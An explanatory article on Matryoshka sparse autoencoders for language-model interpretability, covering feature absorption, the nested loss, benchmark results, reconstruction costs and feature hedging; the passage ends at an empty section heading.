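# Matryoshka sparse autoencoders after Noa Nabeshima: tests, uses and criticism

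## What are Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, and where did they come from?

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading the internal states of a neural network, usually a language model. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The variant is named after Russian nesting dolls because the first entries of its dictionary form a smaller dictionary that has to work without the rest, and that one contains a smaller one still. Noa Nabeshima published the method in December 2024. A week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published an independent version under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024). Both versions target a fault of ordinary SAEs, whose entries for general concepts develop gaps or vanish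 as the dictionary grows.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers rarely mean anything. The usual working hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model can represent far more concepts than the vector has numbers by letting those directions overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find these directions without labels.

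It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, most of them zero:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

The decoder holds one direction for each entry, multiplies it by the entry's strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent, the number of latents the width, and the average number of active latents per token L0. Training lowers both the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², and the activity of the latents. The classic design limits activity with a penalty on the summed strengths of the latents. A newer design, BatchTopK, has no penalty. It keeps the B × K strongest activations in a batch of B tokens and sets the others to zero, so a token has K active latents on average.

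Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents and "latent" for the SAE unit meant to capture it. Ideally, each feature would have one latent, active exactly when the feature is present. Such a latent could be used to detect, for instance, biased or deceptive behavior. It would also help researchers trace how a model arrives at an output, since they could follow a single "name" latent instead of a hundred latents for particular names.

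### How sparsity produces absorption

Training optimizes for accurate reconstruction with little latent activity, not for one latent per feature. The two goals produce different results when features form a hierarchy, meaning that one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent). The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of "pig", which implies "mammal".

One consequence is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one as width grows. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for "starts with L", one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. They do not consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to find. But splitting can also leave the general concept without a latent, even if the language model uses that concept. In *Learning Multi-Level Features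 with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe a "punctuation mark" latent that splits into separate latents for periods, commas and question marks.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent survives but doesn't fire on some cases that a more specific latent covers. Nabeshima's main example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. An SAE with 1,000 latents had a nearly identical latent, but it often didn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue". Two other latents covered those names, one for Sue and one for Lily and similar names such as Lila. The decoder direction of the Lily latent probably still encoded that Lily is a female name, but nobody could tell this from which latents were active.

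A small calculation shows why training favors absorption. Suppose a parent feature ("female word") is active alone on 30% of tokens and together with its child ("Lily") on another 10%. An SAE with one clean latent for each feature uses one latent on the first group of tokens and two on the second, an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 active latents per token. With absorption, the child latent's decoder direction also includes the parent's direction, and the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Every token with either feature then needs only one latent, so the average falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so absorption has the lower loss because it uses fewer active latents.

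Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. Let p₁₀ be the probability of the parent alone, p₁₁ the probability of parent and child together, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The penalty on activity is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, while the reconstruction error is zero for every δ. The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent can reach absorption in small steps. The proof assumes that features are at right angles to each other, that their strengths are equal and constant, and that the child never appears alone. When they loosened the last two assumptions in simulations, they found a milder form of absorption in which the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but weakly. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty but limits the number of active latents in each batch. Using one fewer latent for one feature leaves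 room for another, which lowers the reconstruction error.

The effect also occurs in real language models. One Gemma-2-2B latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off made no significant difference, which showed that the latent had absorbed the direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Adjusting width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

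### The nested loss

Nabeshima's remedy was to train the general latents some of the time without the specific ones. The latents get a fixed order, and the first m of them, called a prefix, count as a small SAE with its own reconstruction x̂ₘ. For a set M of prefix lengths, the last of which is the full width, the reconstruction loss is

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over every m in M.

An ordinary SAE is the special case in which M contains only the full width. Training also uses a sparsity penalty or the BatchTopK rule, and Bussmann and colleagues add a standard auxiliary term. In their largest setup, the prefixes contain 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so the first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one.

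We can see what changes in the Lily example by putting the parent latent first and the child latent second, with M containing the prefix lengths 1 and 2. We assume that both features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

1. With both latents available, the error is zero with or without absorption, as before.
2. With only the parent latent available, absorption leaves a hole. The parent latent is silent on the 10% of tokens that contain both features, so the prefix reconstructs nothing there. The squared error on those tokens is 2, or 0.2 averaged over all tokens.
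3. If the parent latent fires on those tokens too, only the child's part is missing. The squared error is 1, or 0.1 on average.
4. Absorption now adds 0.1 to the error. It still saves some activity, but unless the sparsity penalty is heavy, the saving no longer covers the cost.

The early latent now has to cover Lily because one of the two sums excludes the later latent. The later latent only has to add what the parent latent leaves out. Even in this small example, the change has a side effect. When the parent latent is alone in a sum, it can lower its error further by tilting toward the child, a distortion that *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyzes.

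### Where the idea came from

Ordered representations are older than SAEs. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) trained autoencoders while randomly removing nested sets of hidden units. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) explains that each training step draws a random index k and sets every dimension after k to zero. The first dimension is always kept and the last rarely is, so the most important information moves to the earliest dimensions. Rippel and colleagues proved that, for a simple, partly linear autoencoder, the result is equivalent to principal component analysis, the standard method for ordering directions by how much variation they explain.

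The name and the summed loss come from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), by Kusupati and colleagues. Their method trains embeddings, the vectors that represent images or text in search and classification, so that the first 8 numbers work as an embedding on their own, as do the first 16, and so on up to 2,048. Users can then shorten the vector to fit their computing budget.

Nabeshima cited both lines of work as inspiration and drew prefix lengths at random, much as nested dropout does. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used a fixed list of sizes, following the embedding paper. They thanked Tom White for first suggesting the combination with SAEs. The ordering mainly served compression and fast retrieval in the older work, but in SAEs it is meant to keep general concepts intact.

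### Nabeshima's experiments

The first test used synthetic data, where the true features are known. Nabeshima built a tree of features, similar to a toy model from Chanin and colleagues, in which a child could appear only if its parent did. Each feature had its own direction in a 30-dimensional space and a strength close to 1, and the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents did not fire when their child features appeared. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features on most runs, but sometimes a few latents, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state. Parent latents also tended to fire somewhat more strongly when a child feature was present, which Nabeshima listed as an open puzzle.

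The second test used a 4-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nabeshima first trained ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents as references, then trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs with 25,000 latents. He then searched the large SAEs for the closest match to each reference latent. For the female-words latent, the best match in the Matryoshka SAE had a correlation of 0.98, while the best match in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she".

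That is a single example, chosen by hand. On average, the Matryoshka SAE also matched the latents of the smaller reference SAEs more closely at most places in the model, with exceptions at the very beginning. The average is better evidence, but it takes the latents of a small ordinary SAE as the standard, and nobody knows whether the model uses those concepts. Nabeshima also saw some apparent absorption in the Matryoshka SAE, though less often than in the ordinary one, and its reconstruction was slightly worse.

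Nabeshima originally re-sorted the latents in every batch, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction toward the front. After rechecking the evidence, Nabeshima lost confidence in this step because training without it gave slightly better reconstruction at the same sparsity, solved the toy model about as often, and allowed simpler code.

### The parallel version and the merger

The two versions share the nested loss and differ in nearly everything around it.

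| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 10 per batch: the full SAE and 9 random lengths, mostly short | 5 fixed lengths, from 2,304 to 36,864 |
| Sparsity | Penalty on activations | BatchTopK, 32 active latents on average |
| Order of latents | Re-sorted in every batch | Left to training |
| Language model | 4-layer TinyStories model | Gemma-2-2B |
| Width | 25,000 | 36,864 |
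| Training data | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens |

The choice of prefixes matters most for absorption. With fixed lengths, two latents in the same group are always present or absent together, so the loss doesn't discourage one from absorbing the other. Random lengths can in principle separate any pair. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda acknowledged this possible advantage of Nabeshima's approach, but they expected fixed groups to train more stably and converge faster. The advantage is limited because a random prefix seldom ends exactly between two neighboring latents, and Nabeshima suspected that absorption could persist between such neighbors.

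The second version tested the idea at a larger scale. On Gemma-2-2B, a general-purpose language model, the Matryoshka SAE showed far less absorption than a BatchTopK SAE, but its reconstruction was somewhat worse. The two versions were developed independently, so Bussmann, Leask and Nanda called the coincidence "a natural replication in both directions". The agreement supports the basic idea but gives less support to any particular setting, because almost every setting differed.

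The two sides made contact in the comments under Nabeshima's post before the second version was out, and discussed working together. Their joint paper appeared in March 2025 and in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors and flipped a coin to decide the order of their names. Adam Karvonen and Nanda are the other authors. The paper's toy model uses random prefixes, as Nabeshima's did, while its Gemma-2-2B experiments use fixed ones.

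Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes over random ones after comparing them on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents and 3, 5 or 10 prefixes. Random prefixes did about as well on most measures and slightly worse on two, and they could have complicated training across several GPUs. These are modest reasons, and Bussmann and colleagues concede that their metrics may miss relevant aspects of quality. Most later tests nevertheless used fixed prefixes, so the published scores are better evidence about that design than about the random prefixes Nabeshima started with.

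## How do they score on benchmarks, and what do they cost in reconstruction?

The joint paper's largest experiment measured how much the nested loss reduces absorption on Gemma-2-2B and how much it worsens reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on activations from layer 12, in the middle of the model, using 500 million tokens of text. They trained one SAE at each of five sparsity levels, with an L0 from 20 to 320, and compared them with six other SAE designs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE and BatchTopK compared as follows:

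| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to represent a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | Baseline |

A drop from 72% to 70% raises the unexplained part from 28% to 30%, so the error is about 7% larger. Training takes longer because it involves computing five reconstructions instead of one. Once trained, the SAE takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same width.

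Matryoshka latents also overlap less than BatchTopK latents. Bussmann and colleagues tested this by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents share components, the second SAE can rebuild their directions from a few common parts. When the first SAE had 36,864 latents, the second explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The overlap grew with width in BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant in Matryoshka SAEs.

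Results on sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can detect a concept, have been less consistent. The first Gemma-2-2B test, in December 2024, gave mixed results. In the joint paper, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level and all other designs at low L0. The joint paper's SAEs were nearly twice as wide and the test is noisy, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the method itself.

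### How SAEBench computes its scores

Most of these measurements come from *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues. Researchers had mostly judged new SAE designs by how well the SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. The suite is meant to show whether gains on that measure carry over to practical tasks. The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

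The absorption score uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. It takes four steps:

1. For each letter, the team trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled activations. The probe supplies the direction in which the model encodes, for example, "starts with S".
2. They find the latent that best detects the letter. They add further latents as long as each one clearly improves detection. These are the main latents.
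3. On new words that the probe classifies correctly, they check whether the main latents supply less of that direction than the activation contains, and whether other latents supply some of it.
4. If so, the word's score is A / (A + M), where M is the contribution of the main latents and A that of the others. All remaining words score 0, and the absorption rate is the average.

If the main latent contributes 6 units of the "starts with S" direction and other latents contribute 3, the word scores 3/9, or 0.33. A rate of 0.49 therefore means that other latents carried, on average, about half of the first-letter information in the reconstruction, not that the main latent was inactive on half of the words. The published settings are also permissive, since they count any other latent with a positive contribution, however small. Some of the measured absorption may be accidental overlap between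 directions. Such overlap can affect every SAE, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is more informative than either number alone.

Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a profession, a programming language or the sentiment of a review. For each task, the team picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a classifier on that latent alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. A high score requires one latent to track the concept, even though the SAE was trained without labels for it.

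Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. In one version, the team trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. They then set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

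where the best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% right, removal raises this to 75%, and the best possible accuracy is 90%. The score is then 15/30, or 0.5. An SAE that mixes gender and profession in the same latents does badly, since removing one concept damages the other.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. For instance, the team trains a classifier for each of five professions and sets the latents most relevant to "dentist" to zero. The score is the fall in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average fall for the other classes. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.18.

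The remaining four tests are:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it.
- **Unlearning:** whether switching latents off removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge.
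- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and leave another intact, such as the language people speak there.

### Where Matryoshka SAEs lead, and where they don't

At the largest width and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first in *SAEBench* on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Their lead is least secure on sparse probing, where the team's online summary of *SAEBench* describes them as only "near best". It is much clearer on absorption and SCR, with margins of 30 to 40%.

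The results on width are arguably more important, because ordinary designs have problems when SAEs are wide. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs and generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The team checked whether scores fell because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE, so that removing them has less effect. The general pattern remained when they removed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents. They conclude that Matryoshka is the only design whose ability to separate concepts improves with width. The ReLU SAE, the oldest design, is a partial exception in their detailed results. Its SCR scores also rose between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from the lowest starting point of any design.

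Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than the alternatives above an L0 of 200, and their gains may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. On Pythia-160M, they had no SCR advantage. *SAEBench* suggests that such a small model may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. This is plausible, but it also means that the main result rests on one layer of one model.

Bussmann and colleagues found no advantage on a model trained only on chess games either. Chess is a useful check because the board position gives researchers a definite list of features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at an L0 of 150 or more. The decline may be because 150 active latents is a lot for a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions, but that doesn't explain why there was no gain at low L0.

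The tests have weaknesses. Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, so they hardly separate the designs. Only one of the existing unlearning test sets was usable, because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the others. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real one. *SAEBench* cautions against comparing TPP across models, since classifiers on a random model start from lower accuracy. Still, a high TPP score alone can't show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

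The rankings also compare SAEs only with one another. On several of the tasks, simpler baseline methods beat all SAEs, but the team kept them to cover a broad range of uses. Ranking first among SAEs therefore doesn't prove that an SAE is the right tool for the task.

Karvonen and Nanda, two of the joint paper's four authors, also co-authored the benchmark. People who chose the tests therefore had a stake in one of the methods, so results from other groups carry extra weight. The overlap doesn't invalidate the scores, since the code and the SAEs are public and the competing designs were trained on the same data.

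### Is worse reconstruction a fault?

Bussmann and colleagues, including Nabeshima, argue that Matryoshka SAEs should be expected to reconstruct slightly worse. Researchers usually compare SAEs at the same L0, where absorption improves reconstruction by freeing active latents for other features. The nested loss is meant to remove absorption, so it should also remove this advantage.

In the "Lily" example, perfect reconstruction took an average of 0.5 active latents per token without absorption and 0.4 with it. If both SAEs are limited to an average of 0.4, the one with absorption still reconstructs everything. The one without absorption has to drop a feature on one token in ten, so it loses 0.1 of a total squared length of 0.5, or a fifth of the signal. It is clearly worse by variance explained, although it is the only one with a reliable "female word" latent. *SAEBench* gives the more extreme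 example of an SAE of infinite width, which could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

So some loss is expected, but removing absorption may not account for all of the loss in Matryoshka SAEs. The evidence on this is mixed.

The first piece of evidence is that, at larger L0 values, Gemma-2-2B predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from BatchTopK ones, even though the Matryoshka ones explained less variance. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. That is possible, but in *SAEBench* most designs perform about equally on this measure once L0 exceeds 100, so the result isn't specific to Matryoshka SAEs. Below 100, where the designs differ clearly, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth out of seven.

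Bussmann and colleagues test the argument more directly in the joint paper's ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time. They ran the following ablations with 65,000 latents and a shorter training run of 200 million tokens.

| Change to the standard design | Effect on model predictions | Effect on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each loss by the number of latents it adds | Better, about equal to BatchTopK | More absorption, worse SCR |
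| Three prefixes instead of five | Better | More absorption, worse SCR |
| Ten prefixes instead of five | Much worse | Slightly less absorption, much lower interpretability scores |
| Stop later groups from influencing earlier ones | Worse | Less absorption at low L0, worse SCR and sparse probing |

The first two rows support the argument. Weakening the nested loss moves the SAE back toward an ordinary one, with better predictions and more absorption. The other two rows show the argument's limits. Using ten prefixes raised the loss a great deal but removed only a little more absorption. Stopping the influence of later groups lowered absorption at low L0 but made the latents worse on other tests, so lower absorption evidently doesn't always mean better latents.

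Using random prefixes instead of fixed ones made little difference in the joint paper, so that probably doesn't explain the poorer reconstruction. The standard settings seem to be a reasonable compromise, but only between scores on these particular tests. Whatever its cause, the poorer reconstruction matters to someone who needs accuracy at low L0, for example to run a model on the reconstructions.

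### Nested training compared with pruning

Nested training may be unnecessary if the aim is only to have a small dictionary inside a large one. Researchers could instead train an ordinary SAE, rank its latents by importance and keep the top ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares the two approaches. Peter and Søgaard arrived at nested SAEs independently and had no part in SAEBench or the joint paper.

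They trained SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as in the joint paper. The nested SAE had sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. For the alternative, they sorted the latents of an ordinary SAE by their average squared activation. The order of latents doesn't affect an ordinary SAE's full reconstruction, but sorting them lets users cut off the least important ones.

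At every reduced size, the nested SAE reconstructed the activations better than the pruned one, and the language model's predictions worsened less. At full width, it performed almost the same as an ordinary SAE on both measures, so nesting barely harmed reconstruction in this experiment. This is probably because the nesting was weak. The smallest prefix had 16,384 latents, eight times as many as in the joint paper, and the joint paper's own test with three prefixes also reduced the harm to reconstruction. Peter and Søgaard did not measure absorption, so we can't tell whether their SAE still reduced it.

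The two groups got conflicting results on how good the inner dictionaries are. Peter and Søgaard found that the first 16,000 latents of their large nested SAE did better than an ordinary SAE trained at that size. Bussmann and colleagues trained a separate BatchTopK SAE to match each of their five prefixes in width and sparsity, and the separate SAEs explained more variance than the prefixes did. The experiments differ in layer, prefix lengths and activation rule, and no test has shown which of these differences matters, so it would be premature to assume that one Matryoshka SAE can replace a set of SAEs of different widths without loss.

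Interpretability was the nested SAE's weak point. Peter and Søgaard had a language model describe each latent and then predict its activations from the description, and the nested SAE scored lower than the ordinary ones. The joint paper, by contrast, had found Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs about equal on a similar test. Within the nested SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.57 for the outermost group to 0.74 for the innermost, so the early latents were the easiest to understand and the later ones pulled the average down.

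Nested training also slowed training less here than in the joint paper. Each step took about 1.25 times as long as for an ordinary SAE, with three sizes instead of five and code designed for sparse activations. Drawing the prefix length at random for each step improved the results further. This counts in favor of Nabeshima's original design, although the measures covered reconstruction, not the quality of the latents.

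### A test with known features

All of the tests on language models are limited because nobody knows which features the model really has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features they had defined themselves. They also wanted a less noisy test, because comparing small changes with SAEBench requires many training runs per design, which takes a lot of compute on language models. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, so the tests are separate but the teams are not fully independent.

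The artificial data imitate several properties of real activations. The features share a space of 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Some features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds of all the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees of parents and children, and children of the same parent are never active together. On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points for each setting.

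They measured the quality of the latents in two ways. The first matches latents to true features one to one and averages the similarity of their directions. The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes the F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with what share of the feature's occurrences it catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

Matryoshka SAEs came first on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they explained little variance compared with the other designs. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed even better while their latents got worse, because they were exploiting accidental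 overlaps instead of finding the features.

This is the best available support for the argument about reconstruction, because the true features are known and the result doesn't depend on first letters or guesses about what a language model represents. The design with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents. The ranking also held in most variations of the data, including a deeper hierarchy. In one exception, where each feature's strength varied widely, an older design with a simple sparsity penalty matched the true directions best.

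At low L0, many latents in the Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired, which wasted capacity and lowered the scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by adding a loss term that gives rarely used latents in each prefix a separate training signal. Their main results include this term, so they apply to a slightly improved version of the published method. The improvement suggests that Matryoshka SAEs can keep their better latents without losing as much reconstruction quality.

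The artificial data may also favor Matryoshka SAEs, because they are built for hierarchies and most of the artificial features belong to one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how hierarchical the features of real language models are. They tested a deeper hierarchy but not data without a hierarchy, so the results don't show how much of the lead would remain if features were mostly unrelated.

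Even under these conditions, 0.88 was well below the average F1 of 0.974 that linear probes reached on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear classifier could therefore read these features from the activations more accurately than any SAE did. The probes were trained with labels on the same data, however, and researchers don't have such labels when they use an SAE to discover unknown concepts.

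## Do they solve feature absorption?

Matryoshka SAEs reduce feature absorption but don't eliminate it, and the nested loss introduces another distortion. David Chanin, the first author of the absorption paper, pointed this out in a comment on Nabeshima's post (listed on the Alignment Forum under *All of chanind's Comments + Replies*).

In a test by Chanin, the nested loss carried a fault of narrow SAEs into the early latents of a wider one. The test used one parent feature and two children, all equally strong and at right angles to each other, and a Matryoshka SAE with a first prefix of one latent and a full width of three. The first latent pointed mostly at the parent but partly at both children, and each child latent pointed slightly away from the other child. An ordinary SAE with a single latent learned the same mixed direction as the first latent. This contradicts an assumption behind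 the nested loss, that a small SAE with no room for child latents will learn the parent feature cleanly.

Nabeshima had seen similar mixing in the original toy model, even when the loss included every possible prefix in every batch. Some prefixes include the parent latent but not the child latent, and Nabeshima suspected that the large errors on these prefixes push the parent latent to cover a little of each child. The child latents then have to cancel the part that belongs to their siblings.

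In forum replies (listed under *All of Noa Nabeshima's Comments + Replies*), Nabeshima thought that a different choice of prefixes might help somewhat but wouldn't properly solve the problem. Nabeshima also questioned whether the toy model's "true features" are the right target. In Nabeshima's example, a parent feature occurs with one child feature 40% of the time, with another child 40% of the time, and alone the other 20%. The activations then form three clusters that point in similar directions, and a latent meaning "one of these three clusters" would reasonably include a little of each child. Nabeshima called this reasoning sketchy and said there was no good answer yet to how SAEs should behave in such cases. Chanin replied that SAEs should at least find the known true features in toy models, and that he had little faith in their results on real language models if they couldn't.

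The mixing matters more for steering than for detection. If the children never appear without the parent, the mixed latent can still fire on exactly the right tokens, so it works as a detector. But its direction is wrong, so adding it to a model's activations to steer behavior also adds some of each child.

### Why a single latent mixes two features

The effect follows from the reconstruction loss, as a small example shows. An SAE has one latent of length 1, which uses the same direction to read activations and to rebuild them. The parent and child features also have length 1 and are at right angles. The parent is active alone with probability 0.3 and together with its child with probability 0.1. If the latent gives the child t times as much weight as the parent, the expected squared error is

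E(t) = 0.5 − [0.3 + 0.1(1 + t)²] / (1 + t²)

The 0.5 is the average squared length of the activations, and the rest is what the latent recovers. The error is lowest at a t of about 0.30:

| Direction of the latent | Error on parent alone | Error on parent with child | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Parent plus 0.30 of the child | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent makes a small error on the common tokens and removes more than half of the error on the rarer ones. Training therefore favors the mixed latent, although researchers want the clean one. The mixing gets stronger as the child appears more often with the parent. If we swap the two probabilities, the best direction gives the child about 0.85 of the parent's weight.

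This also explains why, in Nabeshima's first experiments, parent latents fired more strongly when a child was present. The mixed latent responds to both parent and child, so its activation is 0.96 on the parent alone and 1.25 on the parent with its child.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso call this effect feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they contrast it with absorption:

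| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few active latents | Pressure to reconstruct well with too few latents |
| Latents | Parent and child each have one | One of the features has none |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent on some cases | Contains part of another feature |
| Effect of a wider SAE | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Features involved | Parent and child | Any correlated features |

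Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together but could also occur apart, a single latent mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was high. A high penalty prevented this because the mixed latent also fired when only the second feature was present, which raised its activity. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second one, and raising the penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in both cases.

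To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso relied on the fact that a hedging latent should change when the missing feature gets its own latent:

1. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made two copies.
2. They added 64 new latents to one copy and trained both copies on another 250 million tokens.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the original latents in the two copies, and measured how much of the difference lay along the directions of the new latents.
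4. They subtracted the amount they would expect for 64 random directions. A positive result indicates hedging.

On Gemma-2-2B, they tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging fell as width grew and was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. Separately, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it fired on references to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets, so the two are probably parent and child.

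The score depends partly on how many latents they add, so it is more useful for comparing widths than as an absolute amount. They measured hedging this way only in ordinary SAEs. Their claim that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging is based on toy models and on the similarity between a short prefix and a narrow SAE. That similarity is close enough to take seriously, because the smallest prefix in the joint paper had 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging was greatest in ordinary SAEs.

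### Reweighting the nested loss

Hedging and absorption pull a parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging makes the latent respond more when a child is present, and absorption makes it respond less. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to balance the two by giving each prefix its own weight β:

L(x) = Σ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over every m in M.

This is the usual Matryoshka loss if all weights are 1, and the loss of an ordinary SAE if all weights except the last are 0. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost perfect latents. But training started from the correct solution, so this shows that training roughly preserves the right latents, not that it would find them.

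A single weight also can't suit every child. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly toward the most common child, and the rarest child slightly absorbed the parent.

On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefixes, and set each weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 gave weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Across ten training runs per setting, this multiple beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, TPP and feature splitting, and absorption stayed low. The three could not explain why SCR scores were better at higher multiples, since SCR and TPP should measure much the same thing.

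The joint paper's ablation with weighted losses tested a stronger version of this change, equivalent to a multiple of about 0.5, and it made absorption and SCR worse. The two experiments suggest that mildly reducing the early weights is worthwhile, but the best value depends on which score matters most. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, which they left to future work.

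### Where absorption can survive

The nested loss protects a parent from absorption only if its latent comes before the child's, and training may put them in the wrong order. A commenter on Nabeshima's post gives an example in which the parent is active with probability 0.3 and strength 2, and the child with probability 0.15 and strength 10. Ignoring the parent adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the expected squared error, while ignoring the child adds 0.15 × 10² = 15. The SAE would therefore probably learn the child first and build the parent's direction into the same latent. The commenter says that real language models may never have such features.

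Absorption can also persist between neighboring latents, because random prefixes rarely separate them. Nabeshima expected this when the child feature appears about as often as the parent does without it. Raising the number of prefixes per batch from 10 to 100 produced latents that looked similar at a quick glance, so adding more prefixes may not help.

Fixed prefixes leave more room for absorption, since they never separate latents in the same group. In the joint paper's largest SAE, more than half of all latents are in the last group. The first-letter test probably misses much of the absorption within groups. First letters are common, general features that are likely to have early latents, so the low absorption rate of 0.05 is weak evidence about rarer parent features.

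### Partial absorption in image models

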